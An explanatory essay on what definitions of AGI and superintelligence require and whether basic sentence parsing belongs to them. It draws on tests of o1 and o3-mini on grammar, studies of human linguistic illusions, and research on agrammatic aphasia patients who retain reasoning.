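# What "superhuman intelligence" requires, and whether basic sentence parsing is part of it

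## What the terms mean and where they conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI whose cognitive abilities are about as broad as a person's, and superintelligence means AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything. Both terms compare machines with humans, which quickly gets confusing. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but nobody calls it intelligent. Recent AI systems are harder to classify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reports that current AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and has translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that failed several times on a task about chess positions, although it had already imported a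 chess library and could have written a program to check each position. The paper also reports that current models have trouble with common sense.

Two people can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether such a system is superhumanly intelligent, because they use the term for different purposes. They disagree most sharply about skills that every adult has, such as working out the structure of a sentence.

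### Narrow skill and general ability

Superhuman performance means doing better than a stated group of humans on a stated task, and it can be very narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed. A system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" if it outperforms more than 90%, "virtuoso" if more than 99%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

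The version of the table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts calculator software at Level 0, "Narrow Non-AI", and the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold at Level 5. All three beat every human at their tasks, but the calculator is at Level 0 because the scheme does not count it as AI.

The term AGI began as a contrast to narrow systems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their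 field. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them.

Writers on superintelligence usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect far above the human level in almost every field. His definition is one of many in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

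Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, called the concept of AGI a "fuzzy cloud" in a 2026 essay. The differences between definitions hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of them, and it seemed possible that a system would meet them all at about the same time. But AI abilities turned out to be jagged, with systems performing at expert level on some tasks and failing at others that people find simple. Such a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

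### What parsing is

Parsing is working out how the words of a sentence group together and who does what to whom. The standard example is "I saw the man with the telescope", which allows two groupings:

- I [saw the man] [with the telescope]. The speaker looked through the telescope.
- I saw [the man with the telescope]. The man had the telescope.

Both readings have the same words in the same order. They differ in whether the phrase beginning with "with" modifies the seeing or the person seen, as *Trees* (Anderson, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2022) explains for a nearly identical sentence.

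Linguists have simple tests for such groupings. *Structural ambiguity*, teaching material from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, compares a scientist who "saw the planet with the rings" with one who "saw the planet with the telescope". One test is to ask what the scientist saw. "The planet with the rings" is a good answer, so those words form a unit, but "the planet with the telescope" is a bad one. The grammar allows a reading in which the planet has the telescope, but readers reject it because they know something about planets, so even this small piece of parsing draws on knowledge of the world.

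The number of possible groupings also grows fast. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, start from "Put the block in the box on the table", which has two readings, and point out that the count rises combinatorially with each further phrase of this kind. "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope" already has five. For sentences built like this one, with $n$ such phrases at the end, the count is the Catalan number $C_{n+1}$, where

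$$C_k = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}.$$

That gives 2, 5, 14 and 42 readings for one to four phrases, and 58,786 for ten. People settle on one reading and rarely notice the others.

"Parsing" can also refer to different skills. Understanding a sentence means working out what it means, for example knowing who had the telescope when the story makes that clear. Judging grammaticality means noticing that "I saw the man the telescope with" is not grammatical English. Describing structure means stating, in a linguist's terms or with a tree diagram, which phrase modifies what. Most adults can understand and judge sentences in their own language without special training or noticeable effort, and from here on "easy task" means a task they can do in that way. Describing structure is not easy in this sense, because it takes lessons and plenty of fluent speakers would fail a test on it.

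Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction in their taxonomy of cognitive abilities. They put language comprehension under perception and producing grammatical sentences under generation, but they put linguistic knowledge under memory, as specialist knowledge alongside law and medicine. A system may therefore understand what it reads even if it draws bad syntax trees, and it may learn to draw perfect trees while learning little more than the notation.

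### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks humans find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recounts that when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but the best robot available for moving the pieces was unreliable. Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic,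 about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it by any absolute standard. They did not notice because, until recently, they had nothing else to compare themselves with. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is good at chess only compared with other humans.

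If this is right, the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much computation a task takes. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes only a hundred single-digit products and some adding, but hardly anyone can do it in their head. Moravec estimated that matching the edge and motion detection in a single human retina takes about a billion computations per second, and nobody feels that as effort. Felt effort depends on how well the brain is suited to a task and how much of the processing reaches awareness.

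Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that the mistake comes naturally partly because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the median. Picking out the cats in a photograph seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while mathematics seems hard because research mathematicians differ enormously in ability. But people may barely differ in a skill because evolution has optimised it heavily in all of them.

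The slogan version of the paradox predicts that sentences will be hard for machines because they are easy for people, but the evolutionary version does not. Erdil regards language as a recent skill that has been optimised far less than vision or muscle control, and so finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. The telescope sentence complicates this a little, because choosing the sensible reading takes common sense, which Moravec grouped with perception as hard for machines.

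Moravec's paradox may be weaker than its fame suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that no one has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out guarantees a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. Narayanan also doubted that AI would become superhuman at reasoning. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that doubt hard to maintain, at least where a computer can check the answer, but they don't affect the sampling objection. That objection doesn't refute the individual examples, but it means that nobody should infer from the paradox alone that a skill easy for people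 will be hard for machines.

### What every definition has to settle

A definition of general or superhuman intelligence needs three parts: a comparator (who the system is compared with), a task set (which tasks count) and an aggregation rule (how the results are combined into one verdict). Many definitions leave at least one of these unstated, and much of the disagreement is about the unstated parts.

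An AI could be compared with a typical adult, an expert, the best person alive or humanity as a whole. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues imagine a comparison group of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, replies that "human" is not a fixed reference point, given how much people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Taking "human level" literally also has odd results. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, because most people cannot either. For parsing, the choice of comparison group matters little when the task is to understand a sentence. It matters a great deal when the task is to describe the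 sentence's structure, because a linguist can do that better than almost everyone else.

Definitions vary even more in the tasks they count. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They also separate systems that can already do the tasks from systems that can learn to do them. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work". According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer. That history is a reason to be suspicious of task sets that happen to fit current machines. A definition that counts every cognitive task includes understanding sentences, whereas one that counts paid work includes it only if some job requires it.

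Majumdar proves that the choice of tasks and weights cannot be avoided. A system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if all the weight is on the first task and fail if it is all on the second. The proof is almost trivial, but it shows that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts.

Aggregation sounds like bookkeeping, and it can decide the whole question. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arranges the common rules in one family, the generalised means:

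$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on skill $i$, and $p$ controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. The overall score is the ordinary average when $p=1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, the harmonic mean when $p=-1$, and the lowest score as $p$ approaches minus infinity. A system that scores 100 on nine skills and 10 on parsing would get 91 by the ordinary average, 79 by the geometric mean, 53 by the harmonic mean and 10 by the minimum.

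Fourati argues for stricter rules than averaging, because a severe weakness in memory or reasoning holds back everything that depends on it. Majumdar points out that under the strictest rule, which takes the minimum score, adding one hard enough task lowers the result to the score on that task, whatever else the system can do. Some proposals mix the rules. Burnell and colleagues say a lag in any one of ten broad faculties shows that a system cannot match human generality, but the simplest method they suggest for scoring each faculty is to pool its task scores. A good overall score for perception could then hide a weakness in parsing.

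### Part, prerequisite or evidence

Even with those choices made, a single skill can matter to a definition in different ways. A skill is part of the definition if the task set lists it. Burnell and colleagues list language comprehension, so misreading the telescope sentence directly lowers a system's score.

Basic sentence parsing is a prerequisite for superhuman intelligence if the tasks listed in the definition depend on it. A definition limited to paid work may never mention parsing, but a system that attaches a condition to the wrong noun will draft bad contracts. However, a machine may not need every skill that a person needs for a task, since it may reach the same result in another way. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so.

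Sentence parsing is evidence if it only indicates something else. A system that reads the telescope sentence correctly and then fails on a reworded copy may be relying on remembered text, which would cast doubt on its other scores too, even under a definition that doesn't mention language. How much doubt depends on whether abilities are correlated in machines as they are in people. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so an examiner can learn a lot from a surprising failure. *Cognitive Dark Matter* warns that, with current AI models, intuitions about how performance on one task carries over to another are badly off.

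## Can language models parse basic sentences? The tests of o1 and o3

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, call expertise in the hierarchical structure of sentences "a core component" of a successful AGI. Hierarchical structure means phrases inside other phrases, as "on the hill" sits inside "the man on the hill". On this view grammar is part of the definition, so a system without it is not an AGI, whatever else it can do. They state this premise without arguing for it. Their evidence is for another claim, that language models lack the expertise. (A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.)

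Murphy and colleagues tested o3-mini-high. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 as a small, cheap reasoning model, one that works through intermediate steps before answering, and "high" is its highest effort setting. They gave it 26 prompts in the chat interface, then ran each three more times through OpenAI's programming interface, with much the same accuracy. The model had no trouble with the early prompts. It produced a palindrome containing "knight", counted the r's in "strawberry" and worked out who "they" refers to in "Professors were mean but teachers were nice, they were likely moody". It did badly on most of the later prompts.

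### Glarts, athletes and a missing verb

"Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is a grammatical sentence, because "dog" can also be a verb meaning to follow closely. o3 correctly accepted it. Murphy and colleagues then invented the word "glart", which could mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. o3 answered that it is. Going through it word by word shows the problem:

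1. *Glarts* is a noun, and the subject of the whole sentence.
2. *glarts* is another noun. It opens a relative clause with "that" left out, as in "people (that) dogs like".
3. *glart* is the verb of that clause. So far the sentence means "glarts that glarts please".
4. *glart* is the main verb.
5. *glarts* is its object. The sentence is now complete: "Glarts that glarts please please glarts."
6. *glarts* is left over. It could open a second relative clause, but that clause would need a verb, and the sentence has ended.

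Adding a seventh word, "glart", would make the sentence grammatical, with the meaning "Glarts that glarts please please glarts that glarts please." The six-word version could also be grammatical if the last two words were read as a compound, like "sports fans", but English rarely builds compounds from plural nouns in this way. o3 did not offer that defence, and its explanation mixed up the roles of the words. When Murphy and colleagues added two more copies of "glarts" to the end, o3 accepted that sentence too, and drew a tree diagram with more copies of "glart" than the sentence has.

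They also asked about "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but has no clear meaning. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than tourists have" compares two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't supply a second number. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions, or Escher sentences, after the artist who drew impossible staircases. o3 accepted both this sentence and "More women have finished university than he has".

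Another failure involved centre-embedding, which places a clause in the middle of another clause. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" opens with three nouns, and each needs its own verb. "The hospital" has "had hired" and "the doctor" has "met", but "the nurse" has none. A complete version would be "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired admitted met John". o3 didn't notice the missing verb, and when Murphy and colleagues asked for a tree diagram, it added a second "met".

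Given a list of 16 sentences, o3 rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, such as "Mike tries will win", but also three of the five that Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical. Two of those three are poor test items. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" makes sense only if Saul is a prize, and Murphy and colleagues suggest a painting of Saul, a pet or a robot. o3 rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself" because it judged "John" too far from "himself", which is close to the classical theory of reflexive pronouns, although many speakers accept the sentence. The third sentence, about what "we" think, is a fairer test. Its clause "they expected that pictures of each other would be in the room" is acceptable if "each other" refers to "they", but o3 missed that reading.

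In the next task, o3 graded 24 sentences on a four-point scale from wholly unacceptable to acceptable. Murphy and colleagues classed ten of them as partially acceptable, based on the linguistics literature. o3 gave that grade to only two sentences, and only one of those was among the ten. For example, it rated "The salmon was fast and delicious" acceptable, although "fast" describes the living fish and "delicious" describes the food. But "partially acceptable" here means that only some speakers accept the sentence, so many people would also disagree with the official grades.

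The oddest failure came when Murphy and colleagues asked o3 for a sentence that was "ungrammatical with no room for ambiguity". It produced a surreal but grammatical sentence. When they asked it to break any syntactic rule it liked, it offered "Who did who see?", which can be an ordinary question. They point out that a person could produce an ungrammatical sentence by reciting random words. o3 did produce ungrammatical sentences after they explained its mistakes, so it had the ability but had not used it when first asked.

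### What people make of the same sentences

Murphy and colleagues concede that they have no human scores to compare with the model's. This is a serious gap for the prompts on comparative illusions and missing verbs, which psychologists study because people get them wrong.

Human results on comparative illusions are mixed. In *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018), 64 Americans rated sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). The illusions averaged 3.33, and similar sentences that do make sense averaged 5.82. But people rated illusions of the classic type completely acceptable nearly as often as completely unacceptable. Replacing "more" with "fewer" lowered the illusions' score only from 3.44 to 3.21, and lowered the sensible sentences' score by about as much.

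A larger study, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025), found a stronger illusion. Its 494 participants rated "More students have been to Russia than I have" as natural as the sensible "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". The illusion weakened when "the teacher has" replaced "I have".

The university sentence should be easier to catch. Wellwood and colleagues think people fall for these illusions because they read them as comparing how often something happened, and people normally finish university only once. In their experiment, illusions about things people normally do only once had an average rating of 3.03, against 3.62 for things people can repeat. Yet even the once-only illusions fool many readers. In *Language Processing at Its Trickiest* (2020), a study of 60 Greek speakers, participants answered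 "correct" 28 times to the Greek version of "Fewer people have finished high school than I have". So o3 accepted sentences on which people are divided, and the prompt asked whether they were "acceptable", a word linguists use for how a sentence strikes a speaker.

Accepting them may even be sensible. Zhang and colleagues argue that people treat what they hear as a possibly garbled version of what the speaker meant. If $s_p$ is the sentence they perceive and $s_i$ is one the speaker may have intended, then by Bayes' rule

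$$p(s_i \mid s_p) \propto p(s_i)\,p(s_p \mid s_i).$$

The first term on the right is how likely someone is to want to say $s_i$, and the second is how likely $s_i$ is to come out as $s_p$ by mistake. "Students have been to Russia more than I have" is a plausible thing to say, and moving one word turns it into the sentence the listener heard, so the listener settles on something like it and does not notice the error. Listening this way leads people to misjudge a few trick sentences, but it also lets them understand many ordinary slips of the tongue.

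People also fail to notice missing verbs. The linguist Lyn Frazier described the effect in 1985 and credited the observation to Janet Fodor. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas found that readers had as much trouble with the complete sentence as with the version that lacked its middle verb. The best current explanation, according to *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026), is that readers remember what they have read imperfectly, so by the time they reach the verbs, they have lost track of how many the sentence still needs.

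Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* that people may slip at first but can process such sentences correctly on reflection, and that language models have no comparable excuse. All five researchers later joined the o3 study. Their argument has some merit. The Greek speakers accepted illusions faster than they rejected them, which suggests that catching the error takes extra thought, and o3 did get time to think. It also had the whole sentence in front of it, so a fading memory cannot explain the verb it missed. But people don't always catch the error on reflection either. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues told 199 people that the sentences were unnatural and asked them to fix each one with as few changes as possible. Leaving the sentence unchanged was the third most common response.

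Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested whether earlier language models fall for the linguistic illusions that trick people, and found that syntactic illusions tricked the models more easily than semantic ones. It is therefore risky to assume that o3 accepted the Beijing sentence for the same reasons people do, even though it made the same mistake.

How much these failures matter depends on whom an AGI has to match. If it has to match a typical adult, accepting a comparative illusion or missing a verb in a centre-embedded sentence can't disqualify it, because typical adults do the same. If it has to match an expert, every failure counts against it, since a linguist with a pencil would catch them all. Murphy and colleagues ask for "expertise", but they also describe the flaws they found as basic. Ordinary people can make basic errors too, and Murphy and colleagues have not shown that ordinary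 people avoid these.

### Using a language and describing it

The 26 prompts test very different skills. The table below sorts most of them by whether they involve understanding sentences, judging them or describing their structure.

| Prompts | Task | Skill | Result for o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Say whom a pronoun refers to | Understanding | Reasonable answers |
| 21 | Choose the likelier reading of a sentence about six chairs around "a circular table" | Understanding | Chose the usual reading |
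| 7–12 | Judge single sentences | Judging | Right about "dogs", wrong about the other five |
| 15–16 | Write an ungrammatical sentence | Judging | Failed at first |
| 22–23 | Judge 16 sentences, grade another 24, and explain the answers | Judging, with a linguist's training for the explanations | Mixed |
| 13, 17–20, 25 | Draw trees in a particular theory, or write errors that cause or cancel each other | A linguist's training | Mostly failed |

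o3 got through the prompts that test understanding, the skill every adult has. (The pronoun prompts resemble Winograd sentences, an older test of machine understanding.) Murphy and colleagues fault its answer about the chairs only because it gave no reason why the less likely reading, with more than one table, was possible. Four easy prompts don't prove much, but they are the paper's most direct evidence on whether o3 can work out what an ordinary sentence means, and they went well. Near the other extreme is prompt 25, which asks for ten sentences that each break two rules of grammar in such a way that the errors cancel out. Most fluent speakers would not know where to start.

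Tree diagrams clearly belong with the trained skills, and another test of these skills gave a much better result. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, later revised to cover o1), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested what they call metalinguistic ability, the ability to analyse a language as well as use it. They wrote 90 sentences to analyse and 30 puzzles about the sound patterns of invented languages, all new so that no model could have memorised the answers. They gave these problems to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1, and to Meta's Llama 3.1. Three linguistics graduate students marked the answers, and the majority decided.

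One of the 30 ambiguous sentences, "Eliza wanted her cast out", can mean either that Eliza wanted someone thrown out or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. All four models recognised it as ambiguous, but only o1 drew both structures correctly. Across all 30, o1's trees were right 63% of the time, and no other model got above 33%. The gap was wider for sentences with phrases nested inside phrases of the same type, where o1 scored 87% and the others about 36%. It was widest for sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place, like the "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?". On these, o1 scored 93% and the next best model 27%.

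The trees are better evidence than the yes-or-no answers. Every sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous, so a model could have got full marks for spotting ambiguity by always saying "yes", but it could not have produced a correct tree that way. Beguš and colleagues also asked the models to add another layer to each nested sentence. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1 expanded the part before "was" to "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed". The result is hard to read, but the whole sentence has four nouns and four verbs, and each noun has the right verb. o3-mini-high got the number of verbs wrong in a shorter sentence.

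These results conflict less than they seem to. The o1 that Beguš and colleagues tested was an early version of a different model, while o3-mini was built to be small. Beguš and colleagues asked for trees as computer code that a typesetting program turns into a diagram. Murphy and colleagues asked o3 to draw one, and admit that the drawing tool, rather than o3's grasp of syntax, may have caused the failure. They also asked for a tree of the sentence with the missing verb, which has no correct tree because it is ungrammatical. Beguš and colleagues have no human scores either, but most adults would probably score close to zero, so a definition of AGI that required this skill would exclude most people.

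### Simple questions about who did what

Dentella and colleagues ran the cleanest test of understanding. They wrote 40 short questions using common verbs and proper names, with no pronouns or negation. One gives the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they asked each of seven models every question six times, letting it answer freely half the time and asking for one word the other half. They gave the same questions to 400 people, so this test does have human scores.

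As a group, the models did no better than guessing, though three of them beat chance, ChatGPT-4 with 83% and Llama 2 and Falcon with 66% each. Using a statistical model, Dentella and colleagues estimated that a typical person gets a typical question right about 96% of the time. People also answered repeated questions more consistently than the models did. In one strange error, Google's Gemini was told that "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and replied that nobody could know whether Franck was read to, partly because Gemini lacked information about John's reading material.

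This kind of failure would matter under almost any definition of general intelligence, because the skill is easy and many other tasks depend on it. But the best model was already far ahead of the others, and all seven models are now very old. Dentella and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4 with the best human participants rather than the average, and noted that 51 of the 400 made no mistakes.

Most of the models did better when they had to answer in one word, partly because Dentella and colleagues ignored any nonsense after a correct first word. People did about equally well with or without this limit. If a change of instructions can raise a model's score, a low score may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

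### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and the use of that knowledge, including lapses of memory and attention, *performance*. For example, "The man the woman the child kissed knows jumped" is grammatical, but readers often reject it. Linguists attribute this to memory rather than to ignorance of the rule for relative clauses, since the same readers use that rule every day in shorter sentences.

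Whether a model's mistakes deserve the same charity is disputed, and the answer affects how we interpret one line of experiments. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how Lakretz and colleagues tested early models on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The model has to match "holds" to the singular "man", despite the other nouns nearby. The models were almost perfect when the subject was next to its verb, but they fell below chance when three extra words, such as "near the cabinet", came between them, while people generally did better.

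Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. He showed two versions of a model called Chinchilla two example sentences before testing them. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Eight examples raised both scores further. One or two examples cannot teach a model English grammar, so the models must have learned it already. The test without examples had therefore measured something other than grammar, perhaps whether the model could infer the task.

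Researchers can also avoid asking altogether. A language model's basic output is a probability for each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

$$P(S) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ are the words of the sentence $S$. A model that gives "The key to the cabinets is on the table" a higher probability than the same sentence with "are" has picked up the agreement rule, whatever it would reply to a question about grammar. The comparison works well for two sentences that differ by a word. It works badly for unrelated sentences, because a long sentence or one with rare words is improbable even when it is flawless. Lappin describes a correction for this, called SLOR:

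$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

$P_u(S)$ is the probability the sentence would have if only word frequency mattered, not word order, and $|S|$ is the sentence's length. The score therefore measures how much word order adds, per word.

Asking a model to rate sentences can give different results from measuring the probabilities it assigns to them. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that correlated models' judgments of sentences with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they asked LLaVA to rate sentences shown without a picture, the correlation was only 0.39. When they measured the probabilities that the open models gave to the sentences, all of them, including LLaVA, scored at least 0.72. LLaVA's training had not prepared it to follow written instructions, so its ratings didn't reflect most of what it had learned. For better-trained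 models, asking worked at least as well as measuring, and GPT-4o's ratings reached 0.89.

Probabilities are also an imperfect test of grammaticality, because a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a third method, a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity as the model processes a sentence. The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did. It also worked on other languages after being trained only on English. So models contain information about grammaticality, separate from likelihood, that their probabilities do not fully reflect.

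None of this makes o3's answers about the glarts correct. Users see only what a model writes, so performance is what matters to anyone relying on it. But Murphy and colleagues draw a conclusion about competence, writing that language models "have not yet grasped formal language competence" and that deep learning is hitting a wall which more computing power won't easily overcome. A few dozen written answers from one small model are weak evidence for that, especially since the same model managed to write ungrammatical sentences after they corrected it.

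### Evidence from 2026

o1 and o3-mini are several generations old by late 2026, and more recent evidence on plain grammar favours the machines. Lappin's June 2026 review concludes that language models nearly match people at judging sentences and exceed them in subject-verb agreement. It cites Oh and Linzen's 2025 argument that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything earlier in the text. People have to hold a long sentence in limited memory. If Oh and Linzen are right, machines should eventually have their clearest advantage on nested clauses of the kind o3 got wrong.

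Models also track some of the subtler differences in how acceptable people find sentences. "What did she go out and buy?" sounds fine and "What did she sing and buy?" sounds odd, although both move a question word out of a pair of joined verbs. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between people's ratings of such sentences and a measure based on models' probabilities. These correlations are far from perfect, but they are good evidence that models are sensitive to degrees of acceptability.

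Much of this work uses older or smaller models, and none of it shows how a current model would handle the glarts or the missing verb. But the results make it unlikely that a late-2026 model fails at the ordinary parsing that adults do without effort.

Meanwhile, researchers increasingly report problems with understanding what speakers mean beyond what they literally say. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5, and 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Most people would take Mary to have meant "only if" and conclude that Paul did not get the €50. But Mary never said what would happen if Paul didn't mow, so logic alone leaves the question open. People drew such inferences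 in all four languages. Some models kept to the strict logic, and others applied a single interpretation to every kind of "if" sentence.

A model that reads Mary literally has parsed the sentence correctly but missed the point, so passing a grammar test doesn't guarantee the understanding that people expect from a listener. Two of the new paper's five researchers, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, had also worked on the o3 study, which five months earlier had denied that language models have formal linguistic competence. The new paper suggests that one way to frame the difference is that models have acquired this competence but cannot yet use language in context as people do.

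## People who lose grammar but can still reason

Murphy and colleagues assume that grammar is a core component of general intelligence. One way to test that assumption is to look at people who have lost grammar. Damage to the left side of the brain, for example from a stroke, can cause aphasia, a loss of language. Some people with aphasia become agrammatic, meaning that they can no longer put words together into grammatical sentences. *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* (2023) recounts that until the 1970s researchers treated agrammatism as a problem with speaking and assumed that these patients still understood sentences, which turned out to be false for some of them.

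### Three men who could still do arithmetic

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia (S.A., S.O. and P.R.). The men still recognised many words, and each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. But when they heard "The man killed the lion", they could not reliably pick the matching picture over one in which the lion was the killer. Such sentences are called reversible because swapping the nouns gives another sensible sentence, so only the grammar shows who did what. Half the test sentences were active and half passive, so always taking the first noun as the one acting would have scored only 50%.

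Subtraction is reversible in the same way, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers. Varley and colleagues gave the men 40 subtractions, half of them with the smaller number first. Someone who always took the smaller number from the larger would get 20 right. The men also did 40 divisions on the same pattern and 64 calculations with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). The answer to that one is 6, but working from left to right gives 24.

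| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100) | 42 | 43 | 49 | 50 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (of 40) | 26 | 35 | 21 | 20 |
| Reversible subtractions (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 | – |
| Reversible divisions (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 | – |
| Calculations with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 | – |

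The men rarely misread the structure of the bracket problems, though their scores on these look less impressive than their other scores. Only seven of their 52 wrong answers came from working left to right. Some problems had brackets inside brackets, much as sentences have phrases inside phrases.

Varley and colleagues also asked for a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and so on. In a similar series, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and 2.999, then added more nines. This takes a rule that can apply to its own results without end. Linguists call this property recursion and regard it as central to grammar. Out of 30 such numbers, S.A. got 30 right, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19, though none of the three could put together a new clause.

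The patients weren't doing the sums in words either. When S.O. was asked to label sets of up to 20 counters, he wrote the right digits every time but the right number word only 14% of the time.

### Causes, beliefs and rules

Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal had already tested S.A., a retired police officer, on other kinds of reasoning in 2000. Those results matter because arithmetic might survive as a special case, since schools drill it so thoroughly. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes the experiments. S.A. saw a picture of an event and pointed to its likely cause. For a car that had crashed into a tree, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on a standard intelligence-test task that involved arranging pictures into a sensible story.

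Varley and Siegal then tested S.A.'s theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. They showed him a pillbox full of buttons and asked what someone else would think was inside. To answer "pills", S.A. had to separate what he knew from what another person would believe. He had some difficulty but scored well above chance. Another agrammatic man, M.R., got all five of his theory-of-mind questions right.

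The most recent study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), tested S.A. again at 78, along with G.S., a 50-year-old patient. Both scored at or below chance on understanding sentences. In one task, they saw how a list of numbers changed, for example from 5, 7 to 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they had to complete patterns of shapes, and S.A. got 25 out of 30 right and G.S. 26. Kean and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning survives severe aphasia.

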